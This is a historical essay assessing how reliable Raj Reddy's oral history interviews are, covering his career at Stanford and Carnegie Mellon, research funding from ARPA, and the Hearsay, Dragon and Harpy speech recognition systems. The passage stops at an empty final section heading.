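# Raj Reddy's oral history interviews on artificial intelligence

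## The interviews and how far they can be trusted

Raj Reddy is an Indian-born American computer scientist who spent most of his career trying to make computers recognise speech. In 1994 he and Edward Feigenbaum, a former Stanford colleague, shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for designing and building large artificial intelligence systems. Reddy has given four long oral history interviews, which were recorded and transcribed for archives to keep as historical sources. One took place in 1991, one in 2018 and two in 2021.

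Reddy comes from Katur, a farming village of about 500 people near Madras (now Chennai) in southern India. In *Oral History of Raj Reddy*, recorded by the museum curator Hansen Hsu (2021), he remembers a childhood without electricity or running water, and a wartime school so short of paper that pupils wrote their letters in sand. He trained as a civil engineer, graduated in 1958 and left for Australia, where he first used a computer in 1959, at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. After about three years at IBM in Australia, he went to Stanford in 1963 and finished a doctorate there in 1966 under John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. RICH's *Dr. Raj Reddy*, a profile from a research body in the Indian state of Telangana, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Portrait of Raj Reddy* agree on the posts that followed. He taught at Stanford until 1969, then moved to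 Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Robotics Institute from 1979 to 1991 and was dean of the School of Computer Science from 1991 to 1999.

### Artificial intelligence and ARPA

McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" (AI) for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. Reddy told Hsu that the founders first wanted machines to do things people regard as clever, such as playing chess and proving theorems. Over the next ten years the aim widened to anything a person can do, including walking, seeing, hearing and talking. Reddy worked on the perceptual side of the field, which turned out to be much harder than expected because people cannot say how they recognise a word or a face.

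Researchers have built such systems in two broad ways. In a knowledge-based system, people write in the rules and facts, while a statistical system's behaviour comes from estimates made on large amounts of data. Neural networks, which dominate AI today, are statistical systems made of many simple connected units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections. Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon leaned towards hand-written knowledge in the 1970s, but he has since come to believe that data and computing power mattered more. Because he describes those years knowing which methods succeeded, hindsight may affect his explanations of why they did.

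Most of this work was funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the US Defense Department created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. Its Information Processing Techniques Office funded computing research from 1962, at first under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In John Markoff's (2018) *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy*, Reddy says that Licklider picked three places where the key people already worked, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and funded them. The office could also fund work towards a particular result, as it did from 1971 to 1976 with its Speech Understanding Research programme, the ARPA speech project, which set several groups one shared target.

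### Four sessions, three purposes

Arthur Norberg of the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, made the earliest recording, *Oral history interview with Raj Reddy* (Norberg, 1991), in Pittsburgh on 12 June 1991. The transcript, numbered OH 231, is 40 pages long. Norberg was then gathering material for a history of ARPA's computing office, which he and Judy O'Neill published in 1996 as *Transforming Computer Technology*, and his other interviews of the period lean toward the same subject. *Oral history interview with Saul Amarel* (Norberg, 1989) is mostly about the office, which Amarel had joined as director in 1985. *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991) covers research funding and the growth of the AI community. Newell was Reddy's senior colleague at Carnegie Mellon, and his interview finished on the same day as Reddy's.

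The topics in the abstract of Reddy's 1991 interview fit that purpose. They include his speech research, how researchers interacted at the Stanford AI laboratory (the group McCarthy founded in the early 1960s), DARPA's funding, the directions AI research took from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the growing number of principal investigators, the researchers responsible for a grant. The abstract does not mention the dangers of AI or its effects on society. Stanford also keeps a copy of a Reddy transcript, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Charles Babbage Institute Oral History Collection*, which lists him among the people whose interviews the university holds as sources on its own computer science department and AI laboratory.

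Markoff's interview belongs to a series on winners of the Turing Award, run by the prize's sponsor, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He recorded it on 26 February 2018 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. It lasted more than three hours, and the transcript is 59 pages long. Because the series is about prizewinners, the interview covers Reddy's whole life. Markoff asked what Reddy's father grew (mostly rice, and indigo for dye) before he turned to the work that won the award. Markoff had also reported on technology for the *New York Times* for many years, and his closing questions were ones a journalist would ask in 2018. He asked whether machines would ever be able to do the vast majority of what people can do, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether Reddy shared the fears of Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk about hostile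 machines.

The two 2021 sessions took place because the Computer History Museum had made Reddy a Fellow, its honour for pioneers. Hsu held the first over Zoom on 14 April, and the transcript runs to 52 pages. Parts of it were clearly meant for an award film. Hsu had Reddy introduce himself with the words "I am" and then asked for another take. Later he asked Reddy to explain his breakthrough for a high-school student, describe his worries about new technology, and give one word of advice for young innovators. At that point a colleague interrupted so that Reddy could begin again with a cleaner opening. Slogans produced this way, such as "think out of the box", deserve less weight than the long and rather untidy answers around them.

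*Oral History of Raj Reddy, Part 2 of 2* (Hsu, 2021, 36 pages) records the second session, held in Mountain View on 23 November, in which Hsu and Reddy went back over the engineering. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Reddy, Raj oral history, part 2 of 2*, lists subjects including the design of his speech systems and the Stanford robot arm, as well as ethics and AGI.

Reddy sounds more worried about AI in the 2021 interview than in the 1991 one, but much of the difference comes from the questions he was asked. Norberg was writing about a funding office, and by 2018 any interviewer would have asked about dangerous machines. Some of the difference does reflect a change in Reddy's thinking. When Hsu asked whether he had considered the social effects of his speech work in the 1960s, Reddy answered "Not at all", and said that he had not thought seriously about social effects until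 the 1990s.

Reddy's own position had also changed. When Norberg interviewed him in 1991, he was still running a large institute and, by his later account to Markoff, had recently chaired ISAT, a group that advises DARPA. He therefore had close ties to the agency he was discussing. In 2018 and 2021 he had no institute to protect. However, the ARPA speech project was only 15 years in the past when Norberg interviewed him, compared with 42 years when Markoff did.

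### What his memory is good for

The interviews are most useful on Reddy's motives, his relationships and how decisions felt to him, which no grant report would contain. Reddy told Markoff that he came to AI by reading papers in his spare time at IBM and thinking that if such a thing were possible, "I should be right there." He came to speech almost by accident. McCarthy's laboratory had just bought a PDP-1, an early small computer, with a converter that turned sound into numbers, and McCarthy suggested that a student try it out. Reddy told Hsu the same story three years later. His repeating it is not independent confirmation, but he gains nothing by saying that his life's work began because a converter happened to be available.

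The embarrassing stories Reddy tells about himself are also fairly reliable. He told Hsu that Ivan Sutherland, visiting from ARPA, tried out Reddy's first program, which recognised spoken vowels. Sutherland said "ah" and "ee", and the program identified both correctly. Then he whistled, and it reported another "ee", because it had no way to answer "none of these". Everyone laughed, and Reddy was embarrassed. His embarrassment is believable, and the technical point is sound. The date he gives, 1963, is probably wrong, because Sutherland didn't take over ARPA's computing office until 1964.

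An anecdote about Bell Labs, the telephone company's research centre, shows the same split more clearly, because Reddy tells it in all three of the later sessions. Bishnu Atal, a speech researcher there, runs up an enormous computing bill, and a director rescues him by buying him a supercomputer and calling it laboratory equipment. In the version Markoff recorded, Atal had used more than half of Bell Labs' entire budget, and the director was Arno Penzias. In April 2021, Reddy said Atal had used up his department's computer budget in a night or a day, and the director was "Ed David, or someone". In the November session, recorded by Hsu, the director was Penzias again, and the department's budget had gone in one day. Reddy had only heard the story secondhand. It is excellent evidence of what he admires in a manager, but it is not a reliable source on Bell Labs' finances.

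His numbers need similar care. Explaining why speech recognition finally worked, he told Markoff in 2018 that computers had become a million times more powerful, but in April 2021 he told Hsu that the factor was a billion. Neither figure is absurd, since over forty years computing power grows about a millionfold if it doubles every two years and about a billionfold if it doubles every sixteen months. But he does not say which machines he is comparing, so the figures show only that he thought the increase was enormous. At other times he warns the listener himself. He could not remember whether the ARPA speech project had demanded 90 or 95 per cent accuracy, and he referred Hsu to the written report. His earlier paper *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* settles the question, giving the requirement as fewer than 10 per cent semantic errors, or mistakes about what the speaker meant.

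Interviewers can also suggest details. When Hsu suggested in November that the speech programs were written in a language called SAIL, Reddy said "Could be", and then that he thought so. But when Hsu supposed that Reddy had been the first dean of his school, Reddy corrected him, saying he was the second, after Nico Habermann. Reddy seems to correct mistakes about his own career but accept suggestions about technical details, so a detail that the interviewer supplied first should count for little.

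### Three slips

The first slip concerns when the Stanford AI laboratory moved from campus to a building on Arastradero Road, in the nearby hills. When Markoff asked, Reddy said 1965. A few minutes later he recalled that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had spent 1964-65 at Stanford, and he put the move in September 1964, apparently working out the new date from Minsky's stay. Others from the laboratory have said the new quarters opened in 1966, which would make both answers early. Reddy's date for McCarthy's arrival also differs from another source. He guessed that McCarthy had reached Stanford about six months before him, which would mean early 1963, but the abstract of the Charles Babbage Institute's *John McCarthy Interview* (1989) gives 1962. These small differences matter little, since nobody disputes that the laboratory moved or that Reddy worked in it.

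Reddy's dates for Kai-Fu Lee matter more. As a student, Lee built Sphinx, a speech recogniser that relied on statistics and worked for speakers it had never heard, in a department full of people who believed in hand-written knowledge. Reddy told Markoff that Lee came in 1981 or 1982 and took his doctorate in about 1987. He told Hsu in April 2021 that Lee came in "'85 or '87 or something". In November he again put Lee's thesis in 1987, which leaves at most two years for the research if the April dates are right. Lee finished his first degree at Columbia University in 1983, went on to Carnegie Mellon, and received his doctorate in 1988, so neither interview has the right year. Anyone who uses Reddy's dates for the turn from hand-written knowledge to statistics could be several years out, and might mistake a gradual change for a sudden one.

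Reddy told Markoff that Geoffrey Hinton invented the original backpropagation algorithm at Carnegie Mellon (he began to say Stanford, then corrected himself), but the method has earlier origins. Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. It compares the network's answer with the right one, then works backwards from the output through each layer to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error and how to adjust it. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method of calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it in a 1974 Harvard thesis and later proposed it for neural networks. The 1986 *Nature* paper that made the technique famous was by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, of whom only Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon. Hinton himself has rejected being described as the inventor of backpropagation.

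Reddy was partly right. Hinton worked down the corridor from him in the 1980s and helped to show what backpropagation could do. But this mistake, unlike the one about the laboratory's move, favours Reddy's own university, by crediting it with inventing the method that overtook its knowledge-based systems. His claims that give credit to Carnegie Mellon need a source from outside the university.

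## Freedom in research at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon

Reddy credits the success of both Stanford and Carnegie Mellon to leaders who find the money and the machines, let researchers choose their own problems, and look for a way round any rule that blocks them. He calls this "empowering". He told Hsu in April 2021 that his best role model was Allen Newell, who would respond to a new idea by saying he wasn't sure the resources existed but would find them. In Reddy's view, a bad leader kills enthusiasm by saying no on the first day.

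### Nights on the PDP-1

When Reddy reached Stanford in 1963, McCarthy had just won an ARPA grant, and he spent part of it on the PDP-1. Steve Russell and other programmers who had followed McCarthy from MIT spent their days building a system to let several people share the computer. Reddy told Markoff that he would arrive at four, talk to them, and have the machine from six in the evening until eight the next morning. The only other person who wandered in was John Chowning, a musician trying to make the computer produce music.

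Reddy said PDP-1 time cost about $1,000 an hour, which would mean he used $10,000 to $15,000 worth every night. That rate is almost certainly too high. A PDP-1 sold for about $120,000, so nine nights' work would have cost as much as the computer. When he told the story to Hsu, he said computer time at IBM cost $1,000 an hour, which is more believable for a large mainframe, and he may have applied that figure to the PDP-1. He was still very lucky, because few students had a computer to themselves for fourteen hours a night. He could run a program, see it fail and fix it immediately.

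His first project was the program that recognised vowels. Reddy was not a linguist, but vowels seemed a natural place to start because he had grown up speaking Telugu, whose alphabet arranges consonants by how the mouth forms them and gives vowels short and long forms. The program had to decide which vowel the numbers from the PDP-1's sound converter represented, and it did this well as long as the speaker said a vowel. But it sorted every sound into one of ten or fifteen categories, which is why it classified Ivan Sutherland's whistle as "ee". To answer "none of the above", a program must also judge how good its best match is. Reddy told Hsu that he could probably have built such a program but didn't, and that the same problem still troubles people who build recognisers.

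McCarthy was stricter about coursework than about research. Computer science was still a programme inside the mathematics department, and Reddy disliked the requirements so much that he nearly switched to operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. McCarthy persuaded him to stay because a separate department was about to open. McCarthy also refused to excuse him from numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate accurately by computer. By Reddy's account, he was the only one of McCarthy's seven or eight students to pass. He got an A, enjoyed the course, and admits that he would never have learned the material otherwise.

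### Open grants and the man who managed them

Reddy told Markoff that Stanford's ARPA money was a "center of excellence grant where you could do anything you want". He contrasted this with funding at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that was building a mobile robot called Shakey. ARPA asked SRI's researchers what they planned to do and paid for that, he said. The two groups were otherwise close, and one student, Marty Tenenbaum, worked for both.

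The open grant produced a variety of research. Victor Scheinman designed robot arms, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and Chowning worked on music. Chowning's work is probably the best argument for the open grant, since the Defense Department seems unlikely to have commissioned it. In 1967 he found that frequency modulation was a simple way to synthesise rich sounds, and Stanford later licensed the method to Yamaha for its keyboards. But SRI's narrower contracts also led to lasting results. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, who were working on Shakey, published A*, a method programmers still use to find the shortest route between two points. It is hard to argue from these two places that open grants led to better research, though they did allow a wider range of it.

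Researchers could even ignore a direct request from the head of ARPA. In the early 1970s its director, Stephen Lukasik, told a meeting in Monterey that he wanted tools to make the President of the United States more efficient. When Markoff asked whether this had any effect, Reddy said it might have, subconsciously, but he didn't think anyone had changed what they were doing.

ARPA still wanted reports and an account of its money, and McCarthy was not the sort to keep track of millions of dollars. Les Earnest, whom ARPA's managers had known at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, therefore came to run the lab as executive director. Reddy credits Larry Roberts of ARPA with the decision, but Sutherland was in charge of the computing office when Earnest arrived in 1965, so Reddy has probably named the wrong official. He is more convincing on what Earnest contributed, calling him both an amazing scientist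 and a good administrator. Without someone like him, McCarthy could hardly have kept letting people do as they liked.

The laboratory was also, in Reddy's words, "wildly optimistic with no basis". He recalled Marvin Minsky proposing to design and build a Mars rover in 1964-65 and have it driving around the planet in 1967. Reddy himself thought speech recognition might take ten or fifteen years. He blames a shortage of computing power and a failure to see how complex the problems were. The funding may also have contributed, because a bad forecast has few consequences for a researcher with an open grant.

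### Hands, eyes and ears

By 1968 separate groups at Stanford had working programs for speech, vision and controlling a mechanical arm. Earnest suggested combining them in one demonstration. Reddy told Hsu in November 2021 that they had expected this to take a week. It took six months or a year, because different people had written the programs in different ways. In the finished system, a person could tell the computer to pick up the red block in the bottom right-hand corner, and the arm would do it. Stanford's communication department helped make a film of the work, *Hear! Here!*.

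McCarthy, Earnest, Reddy and Pierre Vicens described the system in "A Computer with Hands, Eyes, and Ears", a paper that Reddy presented at a conference in San Francisco in December 1968. In a parallel session, Douglas Engelbart of SRI showed the mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents in what became one of the most famous demonstrations in the history of computing. Reddy told Markoff that he had wanted to see it but had to give his own talk.

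Markoff mentioned that Earnest was bitter about how little credit the Stanford project had received. Reddy wasn't sure that it had received too little. He said Engelbart had shown what people could do with computers, while the AI laboratory was thinking about what a computer could do by itself. He now expects people and computers working together to be the norm for the next ten to fifty years. This is the idea behind his 90-10 rule, in which machines do most of the routine work and people do what machines cannot. But a few minutes later he said that the cooperative work Engelbart proposed had made less long-term difference than speech, vision and search engines. This seems unfair to Engelbart, whose demonstration included the mouse and clickable links, both of which people still use.

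Reddy also says that as a student he already saw computing as a way to strengthen people's mental abilities, as engineering strengthens their physical ones. Newell, Simon and Perlis, his future colleagues, defined computer science more plainly as the study of the phenomena around computers. Reddy's definition is much closer to Engelbart's aims than to those of the paper he presented. Perhaps he held a view that his laboratory's work did not reflect, or his later beliefs have changed how he remembers it.

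### An offer within two days

Reddy left Stanford because of a university rule that discouraged keeping its own doctoral graduates. His department voted unanimously to promote him, but the dean wanted him to work elsewhere for a year first. Berkeley offered him a tenured post after what he thinks was four to six months. Meanwhile, Edward Feigenbaum mentioned to Newell that Reddy was likely to go to Berkeley, and Newell telephoned to invite him to Pittsburgh for a day. Reddy arrived on a Wednesday evening in 1969, spent Thursday with Newell, Herbert Simon and Alan Perlis, and had an offer on Friday morning.

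The speed impressed him, but he says he mainly wanted to work with Newell and Simon. Carnegie Mellon had put him on its waiting list in 1963, when he applied as an unknown student.

Simon studied how people make decisions and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Perlis, an expert on programming languages, headed the department and had received the first Turing Award in 1966. Reddy told Markoff that all three men were leaders but put their egos aside and worked together, and that this "was not the case at MIT and Stanford".

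Two of Norberg's other 1991 interviews are relevant to the comparison. Newell discussed how the Carnegie Mellon department began and the work of Perlis and Reddy, but he is one of the three men Reddy praises, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether they were rivals. Terry Winograd is a better witness on MIT and Stanford, because he took his doctorate at the first and then taught at the second, and he compared their approaches to AI. Reddy never worked at MIT, and his knowledge of Stanford after 1969 has gaps. For example, he told Markoff that Winograd never came to Xerox PARC, the company laboratory near Stanford where Reddy was a consultant, but Winograd told Norberg about the language research he had done there.

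### The reasonable person principle

Reddy credits Newell, Simon and Perlis with setting the tone for what people at Carnegie Mellon call the reasonable person principle, which lets someone with a good idea act on it without asking first. If it goes wrong, colleagues ask whether a reasonable person could have done the same, and if so they accept the mistake. Reddy's example is Jim and Janet Baker, two doctoral students at Rockefeller University who wanted to work on speech but had nobody there to supervise them. They feared that moving would mean starting again, so Reddy asked the head of department, by then Joseph Traub, to spare them a second round of courses and qualifying examinations. Traub said "No problem". Jim Baker went on to build Dragon, one of the speech systems that came out of Reddy's group.

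Newell's best-known favour to Reddy was sole use of a computer. The department had ordered a second PDP-10, a mainframe that many people could share, just as the speech group was preparing a demonstration for ARPA in about 1975. Reddy told Markoff that he asked for the whole machine for six months or a year, and Newell replied, "Sure. Have it." In November 2021 Reddy gave the period as one year. Everyone else in the department had to wait for a machine the department had bought for them too, and Reddy does not say what they thought.

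As a manager, Reddy tried to treat others as Newell had treated him. The civil engineering department would not give tenure to William "Red" Whittaker, a robot builder, because he had published too little. Reddy hired him at the Robotics Institute in 1983 or 1984 as a research scientist, a post Reddy could fill without anyone's permission. He gave Whittaker $30,000 to start work on mobile robots and gave Hans Moravec, who was working on the same subject, $200,000. By Reddy's account, Whittaker delivered more. Reddy admits he "wasn't sure what the hell they were going to do", so he deserves credit for backing both men rather than for predicting which would do better. Whittaker's team later won DARPA's 2007 contest for driverless cars in city traffic.

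### Founding institutes without a vote

The Robotics Institute began with a question from Richard Cyert, the university's president. He came back from Washington in about 1977 having heard that Japan was pulling ahead in robotics, and asked what Carnegie Mellon was doing. Reddy, Newell and Traub told him they were spending perhaps $1 million a year and needed to spend $10 million to $100 million. Cyert put Reddy in touch with Tom Murrin, a senior executive at Westinghouse, the Pittsburgh engineering company. Murrin listened to a presentation and gave $5 million over five years, "sight unseen, no proposal, nothing", as Reddy told Markoff.

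The Office of Naval Research provided the rest of the starting money. Reddy described its share as "a similar amount" in 2018 and as $1 million a year in 2021, and the two figures agree if the navy's grant also ran for five years. The institute opened in 1979 with about ten people, and by 2018 it was spending close to $100 million a year. Westinghouse had some grounds for its generosity, since Murrin had a personal introduction from the president and could question Reddy face to face, in a meeting few researchers could have arranged.

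As dean in the 1990s, Reddy founded more departments in much the same way. In November 2021 he told Hsu how he had started the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, which studies how people use computers: "I didn't ask anybody. I just declared it." He gave a more complicated account in April, saying that some psychologists were threatening to leave for the University of Colorado and that the provost, the university's chief academic officer, phoned him to ask for help in keeping them. Reddy gave the younger ones posts in the new institute. He may never have asked permission, but he did not need to, because he was solving the provost's problem. He also says that the provost and the president supported whatever he wanted to do.

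He did not ask the faculty either. At most universities, a new department has to get through committees and votes, and Reddy regards avoiding these as one of Carnegie Mellon's great strengths. Avoiding them was certainly faster, but it was the dean who had the freedom, and a professor who wanted the money or rooms for something else had less say than at Stanford or MIT. Rooms were especially scarce. In 1984, Whittaker was building a self-driving vehicle outdoors in the snow, and Reddy had to bring the president to see it before asking for space.

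The method failed when more was at risk. When Qatar invited Carnegie Mellon to open a campus in Doha, Reddy could only make the introductions. The trustees worried about terrorism and about what would happen if the campus had to close, and the president, the provost and the university's lawyer spent a long time agreeing on terms.

### The costs of being left alone

Reddy himself gives much of the evidence against his explanation. He told Markoff that McCarthy had great ideas whenever he said something, and that the students might have done "a bigger, better job" if McCarthy had given them more time. He was blunter with Hsu, saying that neither McCarthy nor Feigenbaum knew more about speech than he did, and that he sometimes thought he would have made much more progress with a mentor who could say the right sentence at the right moment.

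One of Reddy's two examples was statistics. He earned an A+ in Emanuel Parzen's course at Stanford but never thought of applying it to his research, because speech seemed to him a completely different subject. When Jim Baker later proposed a statistical method, Reddy said he didn't think it would work but told him he could try it. The statistical approach became standard.

The other example was the choice of what to measure in a sound. Reddy's group began with features such as formants, the frequencies at which the mouth and throat resonate. Better descriptions came later, such as linear predictive coding, which estimates each point in a sound wave from the points just before it. Reddy says the whole process took about twenty years, and that he might have made the right decisions sooner at Bell Labs, where many more people understood speech.

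Reddy is probably too hard on Stanford here. Bishnu Atal at Bell Labs and Fumitada Itakura in Japan developed linear predictive coding for speech in the late 1960s, after Reddy had finished his doctorate. He might have had better advice at Bell Labs and then lost his project, because he told Markoff that a senior director there stopped the work on speech recognition. He could not recall the director's name, but it was probably John Pierce, who attacked the whole field in a 1969 letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?".

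Some people at Carnegie Mellon chose problems they could not solve. Reddy told Hsu in November about a series of Simon's students who, in the late 1960s, tried to make a computer read a textbook chapter and answer the questions at the end. The problem was too hard, so they never finished their doctorates. He mentions them only in passing while explaining what it means to understand language. People whose research failed rarely record oral histories, so a collection of interviews with prizewinners will make freedom in research look safer than it was.

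Only a small group had this freedom. Reddy estimates that the computing community of the 1960s and 1970s had fewer than a thousand members, all of whom knew each other. A researcher with an idea could take it to a friend at ARPA, who would say, "Okay, send us a proposal." A researcher's institution also mattered. Reddy told Hsu that Rick Hayes-Roth had great trouble getting grants and publishing papers at the University of Michigan, but journals accepted his work as soon as he wrote from Carnegie Mellon. Freedom was limited even within this group. Reddy let students try methods he doubted, but he also said that people who wanted to do something different from the head of their laboratory "have to have their own funding".

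He later tried a similar approach with people who had far fewer advantages. In 2008 he helped found a university in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh for the best pupils from rural schools, with about 6,000 in the first intake. Tuition, food and clothing were free, and every student received a laptop. Reddy assumed that such able teenagers would watch recorded lectures and teach themselves. "That's where I was wrong," he told Markoff. Many students arrived in poor health, without shoes and with large gaps in their schooling, and they needed teachers.

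## ARPA's speech project and the systems built for it

The ARPA speech project gave Reddy less freedom than he had at Stanford. From 1971, ARPA paid several groups to reach the same target by the same date and let them choose only their methods.

Speech recognition researchers needed to prove that their field was worth funding. In his 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition?", John Pierce of Bell Labs argued that sponsors were paying for a glamorous idea with no sound economic use, and he compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. He added that people understand blurred speech because they know the language and the subject, so a machine that typed whatever anyone said would need something close to a native speaker's knowledge. He also complained that researchers kept building devices without running experiments that taught them anything, and wrote that most of them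 behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Sponsors had reason to listen, because Pierce had chaired the committee whose 1966 report, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, ended US funding for machine translation.

### One target for every group

Reddy told Hsu in April 2021 that he had pressed ARPA for a speech programme, along with the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel and others. Larry Roberts of ARPA asked what they could do in five years with serious money, and Allen Newell chaired a committee to answer him. Reddy called the committee's 1971 report the "bible" of the project.

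Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce the committee's full list of requirements in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room and through a good microphone, with slight tuning for each speaker. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but its designers could influence the choice of words and restrict speakers to an artificial grammar and a narrow task. It had to keep semantic error below 10 per cent and process speech in no more than a few times the length of the speech itself, on a computer that executed 100 million instructions a second. The committee gave this "a moderate chance of success" by 1976.

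The narrow task was a sensible reply to Pierce. No program in 1971 could contain all of a native speaker's knowledge, but one might contain everything relevant to searching a list of documents. The semantic measure also helped, because a system could misrecognize a small word and still pass if it carried out the right request.

Reddy remembers five groups: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, SRI, and the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). He leaves out the System Development Corporation (SDC), a California software company whose system appears in the final results.

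Reddy calls the project a new way to run research because every group was trying to demonstrate the same thing, whereas researchers usually follow their own curiosity. He says ARPA has worked this way ever since, and gives its driverless car contests as an example. He is right that the groups shared a goal, but they did not take the same test. BBN's system answered questions about travel plans and Carnegie Mellon's searched for documents, each with its own grammar and speakers, so Erman and colleagues found it "extremely difficult" to compare their scores. Reddy told Hsu about a later effort, begun with the US standards bureau, to give every group the same recordings. The driverless car contests, in which everyone faced the same course, owe as much to that later idea as to the speech project.

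### Hearsay's blackboard

Carnegie Mellon's first entry, Hearsay-I, ran in June 1972. Its best-known task was understanding spoken chess moves. Reddy told Hsu in November 2021 that a player might have only about 30 legal moves, so the program could reject any sentence that described an illegal move. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, written soon after the project ended, Reddy reported that Hearsay-I got 21 per cent of chess sentences wrong, against an average of 69 per cent over a wide range of tasks.

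Reddy explains the design by imagining experts who speak different languages but must solve a problem together. Each writes conclusions on a blackboard, and the others can use a conclusion without knowing how its author reached it. In the program, the experts were separate pieces of code called knowledge sources, and the blackboard was a shared store of guesses.

Erman and colleagues describe how the second version, Hearsay-II, handled a sentence:

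1. One knowledge source cut the sound into short segments and labelled each with the speech sounds it might be.
2. Others combined the segments into syllables and the syllables into candidate words. Every guess went on the blackboard with its position in time and a rating of how believable it was.
3. Another looked for neighbouring words that could go together, which gave the program a few fairly reliable "islands" in the sentence.
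4. A prediction program listed the words that the grammar allowed beside an island, and a checking program compared each of them with the sound.
5. A scheduler kept choosing the most promising job until one reading had beaten its rivals or the program had used up its time.

The later steps were necessary because the early ones made so many errors. The candidate words included only about 75 per cent of those the speaker had said, and a correct word typically ranked fourth or fifth among some 20 wrong ones. In one worked example, a user asks whether any of the listed documents are "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". Hearsay-II found the right reading, but before it did, it was still extending incorrect phrases that began "are Reddy".

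In one experiment, Hearsay-II misrecognised 29 per cent of sentences when its scheduler pursued the most promising guesses first and 48 per cent when it ran every available job in no particular order, which also took more than twice as long.

### Dragon and Harpy

James Baker's Dragon, which first ran in April 1974, combined sounds, words and grammar in a single network of states instead of using separate expert modules. Each state stands for a particular sound at a particular place in a possible sentence. Baker treated speech as a hidden Markov model, in which the speaker moves from state to state with certain probabilities and each state produces measurable sounds with certain probabilities. The states are "hidden" because the computer has only the measurements and must work out which route through the network most probably produced them.

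There are far too many routes to list, but Dragon did not need to list them. For each state j at each moment t, it needed only the score of the best route ending there:

score(j, t) = fit(j, t) × the largest value of [score(i, t − 1) × move(i, j)] over all earlier states i

Here fit(j, t) is the probability that state j would produce the sound measured at time t, and move(i, j) is the probability of going from state i to state j. When the sentence ends, the program takes the best final score and traces back the route that produced it. This method, called dynamic programming, always finds the most probable route that the model allows.

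It is also slow. With 1,000 states and 100 time steps, or one second of speech at Dragon's sampling rate, the program must calculate 100,000 scores. Reddy reported that Dragon was five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I but more accurate, getting 51 per cent of sentences wrong on average.

Reddy told Hsu that Baker "invented" this technology. Baker was among the first to use it for speech, but Leonard Baum and colleagues had worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM was developing a similar approach to speech in the same years.

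Reddy then asked another student, Bruce Lowerre, to make Dragon 100 times faster. Reddy told Hsu that he had suggested Lowerre "just ignore 90 percent" of the alternatives and follow the rest. Colleagues next door were writing chess programs that had to skip unpromising moves, and Herbert Simon had long argued that people settle for a good enough answer because they cannot find the best one. Lowerre's system, Harpy, used what is now called beam search. At each step it extended only the best-scoring routes and permanently dropped the others.

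If Harpy keeps 50 of the 1,000 states at each step, and each leads to three others, it calculates 150 scores per step, or about 15,000 for the second of speech, compared with Dragon's 100,000. Reddy describes the beam as a fixed share of the candidates, such as the top 10 per cent, but Erman and colleagues explain that Harpy kept every route whose score came within a set distance of the best one. The search slowed down when the sound was unclear and many routes had similar scores, but Harpy dropped nearly all the other routes when one was well ahead. It typically examined only about 3 per cent of its network.

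Harpy can lose the right answer if it scores badly at the start. For example, a grammar might allow "till noon" and "tell Bob", and a speaker might say "tell Bob" but mumble the first vowel. After one word, "till" has 50 points and "tell" has 38. The next sounds match "Bob" well, adding 40 points, and "noon" badly, adding only 10. Dragon keeps both routes and correctly chooses "tell Bob" by 78 points to 60. If Harpy drops every route more than 10 points behind the leader, it loses "tell" after the first word and can only answer "till noon". A limit of 15 points would have kept the right answer but required more computation on every other sentence. Lowerre had no formula for the best limit and set it by trial runs.

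Harpy also depended heavily on knowledge that people had written into it. Its network contained the possible pronunciations of every word and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took a PDP-10 13 hours to build. Lowerre borrowed the single network and much of the search method from Baker's Dragon, but left out a good part of the statistics, including the probabilities for moving from one state to another.

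### "When in doubt, sprout"

Reddy ran these projects side by side because, as he told Hsu, "I know enough to know that I don't know all the answers." He compared this to a rule of thumb in AI search, "when in doubt, sprout", which means trying several branches when you can't tell which is right. He said he hadn't known the principle at the time, but he described almost the same idea soon after the project ended. He estimated then that a speech system's designer faced between a million and a hundred million possible combinations of choices, and he likened his group's practice of trying several promising approaches at once to beam search.

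Reddy gave the branches unequal support. About ten people worked on Hearsay, two on Dragon (the Bakers), and only Lowerre on Harpy. The best result came from one of the smallest teams, which supports trying several approaches more than it supports Reddy's judgment about which would win. The teams also benefited from being able to borrow from one another. For example, Harpy used the same programs as Hearsay-II for the first stages of processing sound.

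Reddy did the same in the 1980s. He had doubted Baker's idea, and he warned Kai-Fu Lee that a purely statistical recogniser "may not work" but told him to go ahead. Another group built Angel, a knowledge-based recogniser, at the same time. Most researchers then thought that a system had to be trained on one person's voice to be accurate. Reddy disagreed because people understand strangers perfectly well. Harpy had already recognised unfamiliar speakers on a very small task, identifying spoken digits. Reddy reported that one version got 7 per cent of the digits wrong over 20 speakers, ten of them new to it. Lee trained Sphinx on recordings of many speakers, and it could recognise unfamiliar speakers with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

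### Who met the target

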